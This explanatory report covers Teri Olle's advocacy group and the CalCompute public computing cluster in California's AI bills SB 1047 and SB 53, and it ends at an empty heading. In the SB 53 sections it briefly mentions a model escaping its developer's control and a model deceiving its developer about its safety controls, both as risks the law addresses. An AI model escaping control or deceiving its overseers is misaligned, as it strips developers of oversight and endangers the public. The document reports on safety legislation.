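# Teri Olle, Economic Security California Action and the CalCompute public cloud in SB 1047 and SB 53

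## Teri Olle's organisation and the two bills it co-sponsored

Economic Security California Action is an advocacy group that campaigns for cash support to families and against monopoly. It is the California branch of a national network that began in 2016 with a non-profit, the Economic Security Project. Teri Olle led the group while it campaigned for two AI safety bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Both bills placed safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and both included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for AI.

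Economic Security California Action formally sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. It was an unusual sponsor for an AI safety bill because Olle and her colleagues had a background in tax credits, guaranteed income and antitrust, while the other sponsors were organisations that work on AI. The group got involved largely because of CalCompute.

### Compute and co-sponsors

"Compute" is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. A cluster is a large set of these chips connected so they can work on the same job. A cloud cluster is one that people use over the internet without owning the machines.

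Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps. SB 1047 initially set a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the senator's office estimated that a model trained with that much compute would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any system that existed at the time.

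Running nonstop at 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of a leading AI chip in 2024, one chip would need some 3,000 years to reach the threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the second bill, quotes a Washington Post report from March 2024 that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs for all of its work, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. At the assumed speed, the Stanford group would reach the threshold in about 47 years and Meta in a little over three days. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, so both would take longer, but the gap of roughly 5,000 to one is what matters for CalCompute.

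In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft the bill and campaigns for it, and a bill with several such backers has co-sponsors. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its author, and other legislators may join as coauthors. Sponsors have no vote, but they have a recognised place in the process. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 named all three co-sponsors and printed part of a letter in which they and their allies argued for the bill.

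### The organisations

Chris Hughes, Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren co-founded the Economic Security Project. Hughes had earlier co-founded Facebook. Foster had been digital director for the Democratic National Committee and had built the first digital department at the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, according to the Aspen Institute's *Natalie Foster*. Warren is a scholar and community organiser.

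They started with guaranteed income, regular cash payments that recipients can spend as they like. The project gave the first $1 million for Mayor Michael Tubbs's experiment in Stockton, California, which paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years from February 2019 and used no public money. On its California page, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, the group now counts 130 such pilots, more than 30 of them in California, with 40,000 recipients in all. It also says it played a part in the 2019 expansion of the state's tax credits for low-income workers and parents of young children.

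Opposing monopolies became the project's second area of work. In May 2019 Hughes argued in the New York Times that Facebook should be broken up, and that October the project launched a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund with the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations to finance groups that oppose concentrated corporate power. Both areas of work have continued in California since then.

The names of these organisations are easy to confuse. Economic Security Project Action is the national advocacy affiliate of the Economic Security Project. Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, as the California group explained in its first statement on SB 1047, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024). Economic Security California, without "Action", is the Economic Security Project's own programme in the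 state. Wiener's office has printed the sponsor's name in several versions, but the Senate's analysis of SB 53 calls it Economic Security California Action.

This looks like a common American arrangement. Federal tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do but does not limit how much a social welfare organisation may lobby for its cause, so many non-profits run one of each. Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) describes the Economic Security Project as the non-profit and Economic Security California Action as its advocacy arm in the state. Each issued its own press release on the day Newsom signed SB 53. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) quotes Olle as director of Economic Security California Action. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) calls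 Olle "Director of Economic Security Project California" and describes the co-sponsor as an affiliate.

In practice the same people run both organisations. As of August 2026 Taylor Jo Isenberg was executive director of the Economic Security Project and its Action affiliate. Hughes chaired both boards, and Foster and Warren sat on both. Action's board had two extra members, Ben Chin and K. Sabeel Rahman. All 37 staff members listed on Action's *Board of Directors* page also appeared on the project's page of the same name, which listed only two more.

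Hughes and Foster therefore have formal authority over the organisation that co-sponsored the bills, but the campaign's public statements contain no evidence that either woman or man worked on them. As board chair, Hughes presumably knew of and approved such a prominent campaign, but this is a guess based on how boards work. Olle spoke for the group when Wiener introduced SB 1047, when the Assembly passed it and when Newsom signed SB 53. Two other staff members have a documented part in its AI work. Kat Phan, the California research and policy manager, belonged to the team behind the co-sponsorship, according to the biography *Kat Phan*. Becky Chao, the director of policy and research, wrote the project's 2026 memo on how to spread the gains from AI.

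The group's funding is harder to trace. The known funder with the closest link to the AI bills is the Omidyar Network, which helped launch the Antimonopoly Fund in 2019. Omidyar's chief executive praised SB 53 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements that Wiener's office published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. That praise does not show that Omidyar funded the group's work on the bill, and the 2019 fund predates the campaign by more than four years. The group named no funder when it announced its co-sponsorship of SB 1047 or when it celebrated the signing of SB 53, so those statements do not show whether donors from the AI safety field paid for any of the work.

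### Olle's career and present post

Olle was working on cash support well before the AI bills. In May 2019, when Olle was the Economic Security Project's California campaign director, Newsom proposed a larger state tax credit for low-income households and an option to take part of it in monthly payments. According to press clippings in *CA Budget Includes Ambitious Cost-of-Living Refund for Families*, Olle welcomed this option because many families run short every month and a year-end lump sum helps them less. That October, Olle and Rusch (2019), in *Policy proposal to support caregivers of aging and disabled family members*, asked the head of California's Department of Aging to back using the same credit for people who look after relatives. Emily Rusch wrote for CALPIRG, a consumer group, and Olle for Economic Security Project Action.

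The group continued its other economic work after it took up AI. On 8 April 2025, Olle was in Sacramento for two bills, according to Economic Security California Action (2025). She was there to testify for AB 325, which targeted software that lets companies coordinate prices on essentials such as housing and groceries. The group expected the other bill, SB 53, to pass its committee on a consent vote, the procedure for uncontested bills. A year later, the group's policy agenda included *Direct Cash to Help Californians Weather the Affordability Crisis* (2026), and the group was sponsoring another Wiener bill, the BASED Act, which would stop companies from favouring their own products on their own sites. Olle had also become a critic of AI companies whom reporters call for comment. When OpenAI published proposals in April 2026 for sharing the gains from AI, she told Politico that the company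 had not so far contributed to the kinds of policies it was suggesting.

Olle most likely still ran the California group in late 2026 after a promotion, though the title "director" was probably out of date by then. The Economic Security Project's *Board of Directors* page listed Olle as "Director of Economic Security California" in November 2024 and as vice president for the same programme in July 2025. The group's statements kept the older title, and Economic Security California (2026) still used "Director" in its January response to the governor's budget. By August 2026 Olle's title was "Vice President of States Strategy", which suggests a remit beyond California, since the network also has an Illinois branch. However, Olle was still listed first among the staff on the California page, and nobody else there had the title of state director.

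### SB 1047

Wiener announced SB 1047 on 8 February 2024. Its co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research non-profit) and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The bill required developers of models above the threshold to test them for safety before release and protect them against cyberattack. The state's Attorney General could take action against a developer if its irresponsible behaviour caused severe harm or its negligence created an imminent threat to public safety. By late August the bill also protected whistleblowers at the leading AI companies and required developers to test specifically for a model's ability to cause critical harm, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener's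 Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and sent it back to the Senate for a final vote. Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill, presenting it as a way to hold large technology companies accountable. Newsom vetoed it in September and convened a group of experts to advise on rules for the most advanced models. The group's leaders included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

### SB 53

The second bill, SB 53, started out much smaller. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed for its hearing on 8 April 2025 contained only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers. Employees could report a "critical risk" to the authorities without retaliation. The draft defined such a risk as a foreseeable danger that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through certain routes, including a cyberattack and the model's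 escape from its developer's control. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee had passed this version 13 to 0, and the Judiciary Committee received no timely letters of opposition.

Newsom's experts published their final report on 17 June 2025. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", and Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for transparency duties. Under the bill that the Legislature passed in September, the largest developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include cases where a developer finds its model being deceptive about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office said no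 other law in the world required this disclosure. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break these rules. The bill was less demanding than SB 1047 on liability, because it created no new liability for harm caused by models.

The coalition also changed between the two bills. The Secure AI Project, another AI safety organisation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, which was called Encode by the time of SB 53, sponsored both bills. Economic Security California Action was the only one of the four organisations that did not work mainly on AI.

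## Why an anti-monopoly group joined an AI safety campaign

Economic Security California Action approached AI as a monopoly problem. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the headline of the group's press release was about a "public cloud", and safety came last in the subheading. Olle opened her statement by saying that a handful of companies dominated the AI market.

Olle and her colleagues made their case in press statements and newspaper commentary over two years. Put together, the pieces form an argument in five steps:

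1. Building advanced AI takes vast amounts of compute.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of compute.
3. Their dominance shuts out newcomers and lets profit decide what gets built.
4. A public option, meaning a service that government provides alongside private sellers, would widen access to compute and weaken the three companies' hold on it.
5. A law on AI should therefore create a public option as well as safety rules.

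In the February release, Olle said that people with brilliant ideas in science or medicine could not get the tools to pursue them. In May 2024, after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, Olle told reporters through Economic Security California Action that CalCompute would serve researchers and start-ups who "do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

Natalie Foster made the fullest case in January 2025, four months after the veto, in a CalMatters guest commentary titled *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She called compute the highway system of the AI revolution and urged lawmakers not to abandon CalCompute along with the rest of SB 1047. She argued that public options were an old American idea, citing the Postal Service and broadband, where public investment had widened access and helped the economy grow. Foster imagined a publicly funded and run network of supercomputers, open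 to government agencies, researchers and entrepreneurs who could not afford the private market. It would complement private providers rather than replace them.

Unlike the Postal Service, which delivers to every address in the country, a public cluster has a fixed number of chips, and somebody must decide who gets them. The host who interviewed Olle in September 2024 for the podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?* made a closer comparison, to a public library for compute. A library also has a limited stock, and it lends to people who could not buy the whole collection themselves.

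### Compute, cloud companies and newcomers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that general-purpose models improve predictably as developers use more compute, but that some specialised systems do impressive work with far less. Olle's examples of uses for CalCompute were mostly specialised: medical research, climate change and disaster response. Some of that work may not need a giant cluster. If so, the group overstated how much compute good ideas require, but a modest public cluster would be more useful than its critics might expect.

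The three companies have kept their hold on the cloud market since the campaign. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated their combined share of business spending on cloud infrastructure at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market*. The firm's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 67%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Amazon's share had fallen by two percentage points over the previous year, and Google's had risen by two.

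These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including storage and hosting for ordinary business software. They leave out the chips that a company such as Meta buys for its own use. Newer providers, often called neoclouds, specialise in renting out GPUs for AI and are growing quickly, led by CoreWeave. Foster's claim that three companies dominate AI compute is probably roughly right for people who have to rent it, but market shares for the whole cloud cannot prove it.

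It is harder to show that dominance keeps newcomers out. Stanford's language researchers had far fewer chips than Meta, but Meta is not one of the three cloud companies, and the university's main problem may be that chips are expensive. Even in a perfectly competitive market, training a model at SB 1047's threshold might cost more than any university department could pay. In that case, a subsidy would help researchers more than another rival to Amazon would. This objection is an inference, not a criticism from a named opponent of CalCompute. Olle and Foster treated high costs and market power as one barrier.

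Glenn Lockwood, an engineer in the AI infrastructure business who had worked on government supercomputing, rejected the claim that AI has a monopoly problem. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) asked how anyone could see "little competition" in one of the fiercest technology races private industry had ever run. He added that it was too early to predict monopolies because the AI industry did not even have a clear path to profit. His description fits companies that build models better than it fits their suppliers. Start-ups and giants can compete hard to make the best model while all depending on a few sellers of cloud services and chips.

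Lockwood also thought public AI projects would have more trouble finding people than machines. Governments lose experts to companies that pay better, and he considered it naive to expect a cheaper, "mission-driven" workforce. Sastry and colleagues also list talent among the essential inputs to AI, and note that researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before. Neither point shows how often a shortage of chips stops academic work, since Lockwood was giving his own reactions to a policy paper and the Transformer came from Google, which had plenty of chips. But both make it doubtful that compute alone would let outsiders catch up.

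The worry about profit is more persuasive. Companies are likely to neglect research that helps the public but earns them little. Lockwood answered that hunger, disease and climate change are bad for business too, so the companies rich enough to build AI infrastructure have reasons to work on them. That seems too optimistic, because a company can benefit from a healthier population and still leave the unprofitable research to others.

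### Ganesh Sitaraman's case for a public option

Much of the theory behind CalCompute comes from Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who wrote a general book on the subject, *The Public Option* (2019), with Anne Alstott. In March 2024, he and Foster applied the idea to AI in Politico's *How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI*. They described the industry as a "tech stack", a supply chain with applications such as ChatGPT at the top, then the models, then the cloud services that run them, and chips at the bottom. The market becomes more concentrated towards the bottom. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs.

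Foster and Sitaraman saw two dangers in this. A dominant supplier can charge high prices or give its own products better terms than its rivals get, and private companies will tend to pursue profitable innovations. They supported rules requiring equal access and fair prices, as well as a public alternative to the commercial cloud. SB 1047 contained both remedies at that stage.

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared ten public AI programmes around the world. They defined a public option as a resource that government both funds and runs, and that exists alongside private ones. One example was Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to public researchers and to companies. The main alternative is for government to get compute from private firms by contract or donation. This is faster, but it can strengthen companies that already dominate the market.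 A state that runs its own systems learns more about the technology, which makes it a better regulator, but it has to sustain a large public investment for years.

A state that has run large AI systems can better judge whether a company's safety plan makes sense. This expertise is probably the best reason for putting a cluster and safety rules in the same law, although Olle and Foster made little use of the argument.

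CalCompute may not meet Sitaraman's definition of a public option, however. In 2024 he and Foster called Empire AI, a computing centre for New York's universities, a public option. In 2025 he and Parek put it in a different category, "networked collaboration", because the state mainly provides funding while the universities make the technical decisions. Outside firms cannot use Empire AI. Sitaraman and Parek expected CalCompute to resemble it, ideally with the University of California as host. If it does, and start-ups cannot use it, CalCompute will not be the kind of public option that Foster described.

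Sitaraman's support is also not independent confirmation of the group's case, because he and the group were developing the argument together. His 2025 paper grew out of a conference that the Economic Security Project co-hosted, and he and Parek thanked Olle and Becky Chao for their comments.

### Objections to CalCompute

The easiest objection is that a state cluster would be tiny. Empire AI began with about $400 million, which equals roughly seven and a half hours of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue. That revenue was $119 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS' Lead Narrows*. Foster and Sitaraman recognized the problem from the start, writing that both CalCompute and Empire AI would need far more money and that CalCompute, given enough scale, might eventually add "a little competition". The Economic Security Project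 was less careful later. When Newsom signed SB 53, it announced that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market".

The earlier, more modest claim is the credible one. But the size of the cloud market matters only for competition. A laboratory with 68 GPUs would gain a great deal from a share of a few thousand more, however much Amazon was spending. The objection therefore seriously weakens the case that CalCompute could loosen the three companies' hold on the market, but hardly affects the case that it would widen access.

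People close to the campaign worried about scale too. In October 2024 about 30 specialists met in Washington to discuss how to build public AI infrastructure. *Designing a Public AI Workshop* (2024), the account by the organisers, Economic Security Project, lists among the open questions how to avoid "subsidizing what the private sector will already do". It also warns of "not dreaming big enough". These worries conflict, since a bigger public system is more likely to duplicate a private one. Lockwood favoured partnership. Criticising a plan for a complete federal system, from chips to applications, he argued that most of the money would go on copying existing infrastructure. He pointed out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had provided national supercomputers for decades by working with contractors, without owning every part of the supply chain.

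A public cluster would also have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Sitaraman and Parek warned that government purchases could lock in dominant chip makers even while increasing competition among cloud providers, so they argued that governments should choose their hardware strategically. The British designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge University, chose Intel chips over Nvidia's because Intel's open-source software can also run on other companies' hardware, which would make it easier to change supplier later. Sitaraman and Parek said they did not yet know whether this choice would hurt the machine's long-term competitiveness. Switching between chip designers also doesn't remove the dependence on ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips.

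A more awkward question for a safety campaign is whether the state should help more people build powerful AI. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) observed in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. They were writing about AI governance in general, so applying this to CalCompute is an inference, though a plausible one. At the speed assumed earlier for a leading chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach SB 1047's threshold in just under four months if one user had all of it.

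Wiener's first bill partly addressed this concern by requiring the planners of CalCompute to design a process for choosing projects and judging the harm they might cause, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The first objective on their list was to study the safe deployment of large AI models. A public cluster with careful managers could well be safer than a commercial one that sells to any customer who can pay. The small budget is also a safeguard, because managers who share scarce chips among many projects are unlikely to give one user the whole machine for months.

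The last objection is that CalCompute was in the safety bill because of coalition politics. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, described it this way in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, soon after the veto. He credited Olle's network with the idea for CalCompute, called the network a "generic progressive nonprofit" and wrote that "their wish list was combined with ours into a single bill". He did not mean this as a complaint. He relied on anonymous sources and introduced the supposed deal with the word "apparently", so his account is weak evidence about who agreed to what.

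There was probably some bargaining, as there is behind most bills with several sponsors. The safety groups gave up little by including CalCompute, which Sitaraman and Parek described as the uncontroversial part of a bitterly disputed bill. It also gave Wiener an answer to the fear that the bill would hurt start-ups, an objection common enough that 80,000 Hours raised it with Nathan Calvin, who had helped shape the bill. On the day he introduced SB 1047, Wiener said that CalCompute would promote the growth of the AI industry.

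But CalCompute's supporters evidently thought it was worth passing for its own sake, not only as a way to win support for strict safety rules. When Wiener introduced a much smaller bill in 2025, he at first left those rules out but kept CalCompute.

### Common ground with the AI safety groups

Like the other sponsors, Olle opposed letting AI companies regulate themselves. She said in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (August 2024) that a few chief executives and their investors should not "decide what's safe and beneficial for millions of Americans". She compared the moment to the early days of social media. "We blinked", she told Garrison Lovely for *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, and she said the public was still dealing with the results. After the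 veto, she complained in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that people could now only hope for "self-regulation and voluntary commitments".

Olle linked monopoly to safety most directly when SB 53 passed the Assembly. She argued in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) that once a few very large companies dominate a market, "innovation and public safety are at risk". She did not explain how market power makes AI more dangerous. It could plausibly do so by giving companies more political influence, which would help them resist rules. Competition could plausibly make AI more dangerous too, because companies in a close race may be tempted to cut back on testing.

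The sponsors also had a practical reason to agree on CalCompute. The California Assembly's analysts described its purpose under SB 53 as supporting both AI research and safety testing. Outside researchers need chips to examine large models, so the safety groups could expect their field to benefit.

But their fears were different. SB 1047's safety rules targeted catastrophes, while Olle talked mostly about profit, access and who benefits. Some critics of the technology industry think these concerns compete for attention. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* says that prominent stories about existential risk are often "disconnected from people's material realities". The institute, a research organisation, shares Olle's hostility to concentrated corporate power, so an alliance with safety groups was not the obvious choice for someone with her views.

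Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Alexander quoted, also worried about alliances with the left. Writing as a friendly outsider, he warned the safety movement against joining unions and anti-disinformation campaigners in a broad front against AI, because he feared the movement would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He did not object to CalCompute in particular. Alexander was less worried. He thought that left-wing writers had begun to take AI risks seriously, that safety advocates now counted inequality among those risks, and that the fight over SB 1047 had proved that people like him would oppose technology billionaires.

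The two sides could disagree most sharply over concentration. Olle and Foster saw it as the problem, but it can be useful to someone who wants to control dangerous AI, because a government can watch a few large suppliers more easily than hundreds of small ones. Sastry and colleagues say the concentrated supply chain is one reason compute is a good target for regulation, though they also warn that such controls could centralise power. The sponsors of the California bills never had to settle this disagreement, because neither bill broke up a supplier and a small public cluster would not make the chip industry any harder to supervise.

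### Algorithmic price-fixing and AB 325

The group made the same case against a different use of technology in 2025, when it co-sponsored AB 325, a bill by Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry. Antitrust law has long prohibited competitors from agreeing on prices, but software can produce a similar result without the competitors ever meeting. For example, if most landlords in a city use the same program to set rents, it can steer them all towards higher prices. AB 325 was meant to stop companies from using shared pricing software in this way.

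Olle presented AB 325 and SB 53 as a pair. In April 2025, she said through Economic Security California Action that large companies should not have "a stranglehold on AI or be allowed to rig prices with secret algorithms". In both cases, she objected that a few companies controlled a technology that affected everyone and used it for their own gain. AB 325 prohibited a practice, while CalCompute would give people an alternative to the companies. SB 53 as a whole combined restrictions with a public service, which may have seemed natural to Olle.

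AB 325 and SB 53 both cleared their appropriations committees on 29 August 2025. Economic Security California Action's *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025) reports that AB 325 passed 5 to 2 along party lines. Every Democrat supported SB 53, and the Republicans did not vote. Newsom signed AB 325 in October 2025, shortly after he signed SB 53.

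## What the two bills said about CalCompute

SB 1047 originally required a state department to create CalCompute. The version the Legislature passed required only a plan, and only if lawmakers funded it. SB 53 copied that weaker version almost word for word, so the law Newsom signed in 2025 does not build or fund a cluster.

### SB 1047 in the spring of 2024

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April 2024 made the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems, responsible for CalCompute. It required the department to commission consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector, and to report to the Legislature every year.

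The consultants' plan had to cover the cloud market, including who the dominant providers were, how much compute each had and how they priced it. It also had to consider how the state could use computing power in an emergency such as a natural disaster, and whether CalCompute would help keep technology staff in public jobs. The plan also had to include a process for choosing projects and judging their possible harms.

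The department could accept private donations, grants and local funds as well as money from the state budget. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the bill but warned that the donors would probably be the same large companies that SB 1047 regulated, and that a project dependent on their money could give them influence over later rules. The institute wanted the state to limit who could donate and how much say donors had, and to use public money first where possible. The committee's analysts had a similar concern and suggested stronger transparency measures to prevent "cooption by the larger industry".

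The spring version also required operators of large computing clusters, and developers selling access to models above the bill's compute threshold, to publish a uniform price schedule. Neither could discriminate unlawfully or behave anticompetitively when setting prices or deciding who got access. Cluster operators could still give free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers.

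Under the bill, if a cloud company owned part of an AI start-up and charged it less than it charged a rival for the same number of the same chips, the rival could have looked up the published price and complained. In support of the rules, Economic Security California Action argued to the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft owned businesses both above and below the cloud in the supply chain, and so could offer deals that favoured some competitors over others.

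The rules would have applied only to very large clusters. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier of 10^15 operations a second per chip. The number could be lower, because chips run faster with less precise arithmetic, but a small company renting out a few hundred GPUs would clearly have been exempt.

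Even some opponents of SB 1047 supported CalCompute. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill would entrench the largest developers, but it commended the inclusion of the public cluster.

### The version that Newsom vetoed

When the bill reached the Assembly, the Department of Technology was still responsible for CalCompute, according to *SB 1047*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before the final votes in late August, that responsibility moved to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), a larger body that includes the department, as shown in the text that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A consortium of 14 people would write a "framework" for CalCompute by 1 January 2026, but this duty would begin only if a state budget funded it.

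The final text dropped the pricing rules, which were probably in section 22605, since the section numbers jump from 22604 to 22606. Operators of very large clusters still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, but they no longer had to publish their prices. Foster and Sitaraman had wanted both fair-access rules and a public alternative to the commercial cloud. The final text kept only the public alternative, which was now a plan.

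The plan had also lost some of its content. The study of dominant providers and their prices became a general survey of California's cloud infrastructure. The consortium still had to propose a way of choosing users and projects, but it no longer had to evaluate the harm that projects might cause. This weakens the spring version's reassurance to anyone worried about giving more people the means to build powerful AI. The consortium could have added such a check itself, since the framework had to promote AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable".

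Other changes gave universities and unions a larger role. The consortium had to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. Its members could include representatives of labour organisations, and its report had to recommend ways to prioritise the existing public workforce. Only the University of California could accept private donations for the cluster, and only if it hosted it. This prevented donations from going to a state department, but the bill omitted the limits on donors that the Future of Life Institute had requested.

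Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 were about its safety rules. Two Assembly analyses from 2025 quote several passages of his veto message, in which he criticised applying strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them and called for rules based on better evidence. None of those passages mentions CalCompute. He may have had no objection to the idea, though the plan also had no funding, so there was little to object to.

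### How SB 53 carried CalCompute forward

Wiener started again in early 2025 with the least controversial parts of SB 1047. The version of SB 53 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered that April had the subject line "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" and covered only those subjects. Most of its CalCompute text came from the vetoed bill. The main differences were a new deadline of 1 January 2027, a rule that the consortium would dissolve after reporting, and slightly broader wording that allowed funding from a budget act "or other measure".

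By its 8 July version, SB 53 included transparency duties for large developers. The Assembly's privacy committee still listed the bill under its old subject line at a hearing that month, but by August the title was "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". On 5 September, Assembly amendments turned the duties into the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

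Another floor analysis, written for the Assembly, lists 13 sets of changes in those late amendments, including the removal of compulsory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None concerned CalCompute. Legislators and lobbyists were evidently fighting over the safety rules and gave little attention to the plan for a public cluster.

### Section 11546.8, step by step

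The CalCompute part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a single section of the state's Government Code, number 11546.8. It places a consortium inside GovOps and tells it to develop a framework for the cluster. This statutory consortium has 14 seats:

- The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four representatives of the University of California, other universities and research institutions, and national laboratories.
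- The secretary also appoints four experts in technology and AI.
- The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of affected labour organisations.
- The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

The secretary, who is part of the governor's administration, therefore chooses eight of the 14 members. Start-ups have no reserved seat, although the campaign presented them as future users. A founder could qualify as a technology expert, but so could an employee of Amazon or Google. The section has no conflict-of-interest rule, though general state ethics rules may fill some of that gap. SB 1047 would have barred members of its separate safety board from holding a financial interest in the companies they regulated. Members are reimbursed for expenses but receive no pay.

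The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute established within the University of California "to the extent possible", so placement there is preferred but not required. The university has considerable independence under the state constitution, which may explain the cautious wording. If the university becomes the host, it may accept private donations for the project.

The section sets firmer requirements for the cluster itself. CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to train and support its users. The law does not define "fully owned", but the natural reading is that the state or the university cannot meet the requirement just by buying computing time from Amazon. Public ownership would meet part of Sitaraman's definition of a public option. Requiring support staff is sensible, since many researchers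 have never used a large cluster, but it does not help solve Lockwood's problem of how a public body can compete on pay for such staff.

GovOps must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The report has to contain seven things:

1. a survey of California's public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure
2. an analysis of what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, with possible sources of money
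3. recommendations on how to govern and operate it
4. recommendations on the terms of use, including a process for choosing users and projects
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for fair routes into it and a role for CalCompute
6. details of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with outside organisations, showing that they respect the ownership requirement and the preference for the University of California
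7. recommendations on how CalCompute can give priority to the current public sector workforce

The cost analysis and the terms of use matter most because they would determine whether CalCompute is a modest research facility or something closer to a public competitor in the cloud market. The Legislature left both questions open and did not set a size, a budget or a price for computing time.

SB 53 does not specify who the users would be. SB 1047's opening findings had said that academic researchers and start-ups should have access to compute, but SB 53's findings do not repeat this. Section 11546.8 refers only to "expanding access to computational resources". Either a cluster reserved for universities or one open to start-ups could satisfy that wording.

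The consortium dissolves once GovOps submits the report. The section does not require anyone to build the cluster afterwards or specify what should happen if the report is late.

The final subdivision makes the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation", meaning once the Legislature provides money for it. Until then, GovOps has no duty to write the report, and the consortium exists only in the text of the law. The deadline stays the same even if the money comes late. California's financial year begins on 1 July, so money from the first regular budget after the signing would leave six months to appoint the members, study the options and write the report.

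### How a university laboratory would get computing time

Imagine a Californian university laboratory that wants to train a model to forecast wildfire smoke. It needs 64 GPUs for 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours, which would take up almost everything that Stanford's language researchers had in 2024. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the laboratory had nowhere to send an application. Before it could apply, other people had to make these decisions:

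1. The Legislature and the governor had to provide money for the planning work.
2. The secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee had to choose the 14 members.
3. The members had to settle on a framework, including a recommended budget and terms of use.
4. The Legislature had to decide whether to go ahead, and with how large a cluster.
5. The state, private donors or both had to commit money to build and run it.
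6. The University of California had to agree to be the host, or the state had to find another one.
7. The Legislature or the host had to decide who would govern the cluster and hire its staff.
8. The operator had to choose a site, a power supply, chips and any private partners.
9. The governing body had to decide who was eligible, including whether private universities and companies could apply.
10. It also had to decide how to rank requests, whether to charge for computing time and how to screen projects for misuse.

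The procedure in SB 53 ends with the framework. The bill does not assign the later decisions to anyone or set a deadline for them. A single budget bill could approve the cluster, fund it and name a host. The Legislature could also skip the consortium and pay a university to build something. But the laboratory could not force any of this to happen.

### Official cost estimates

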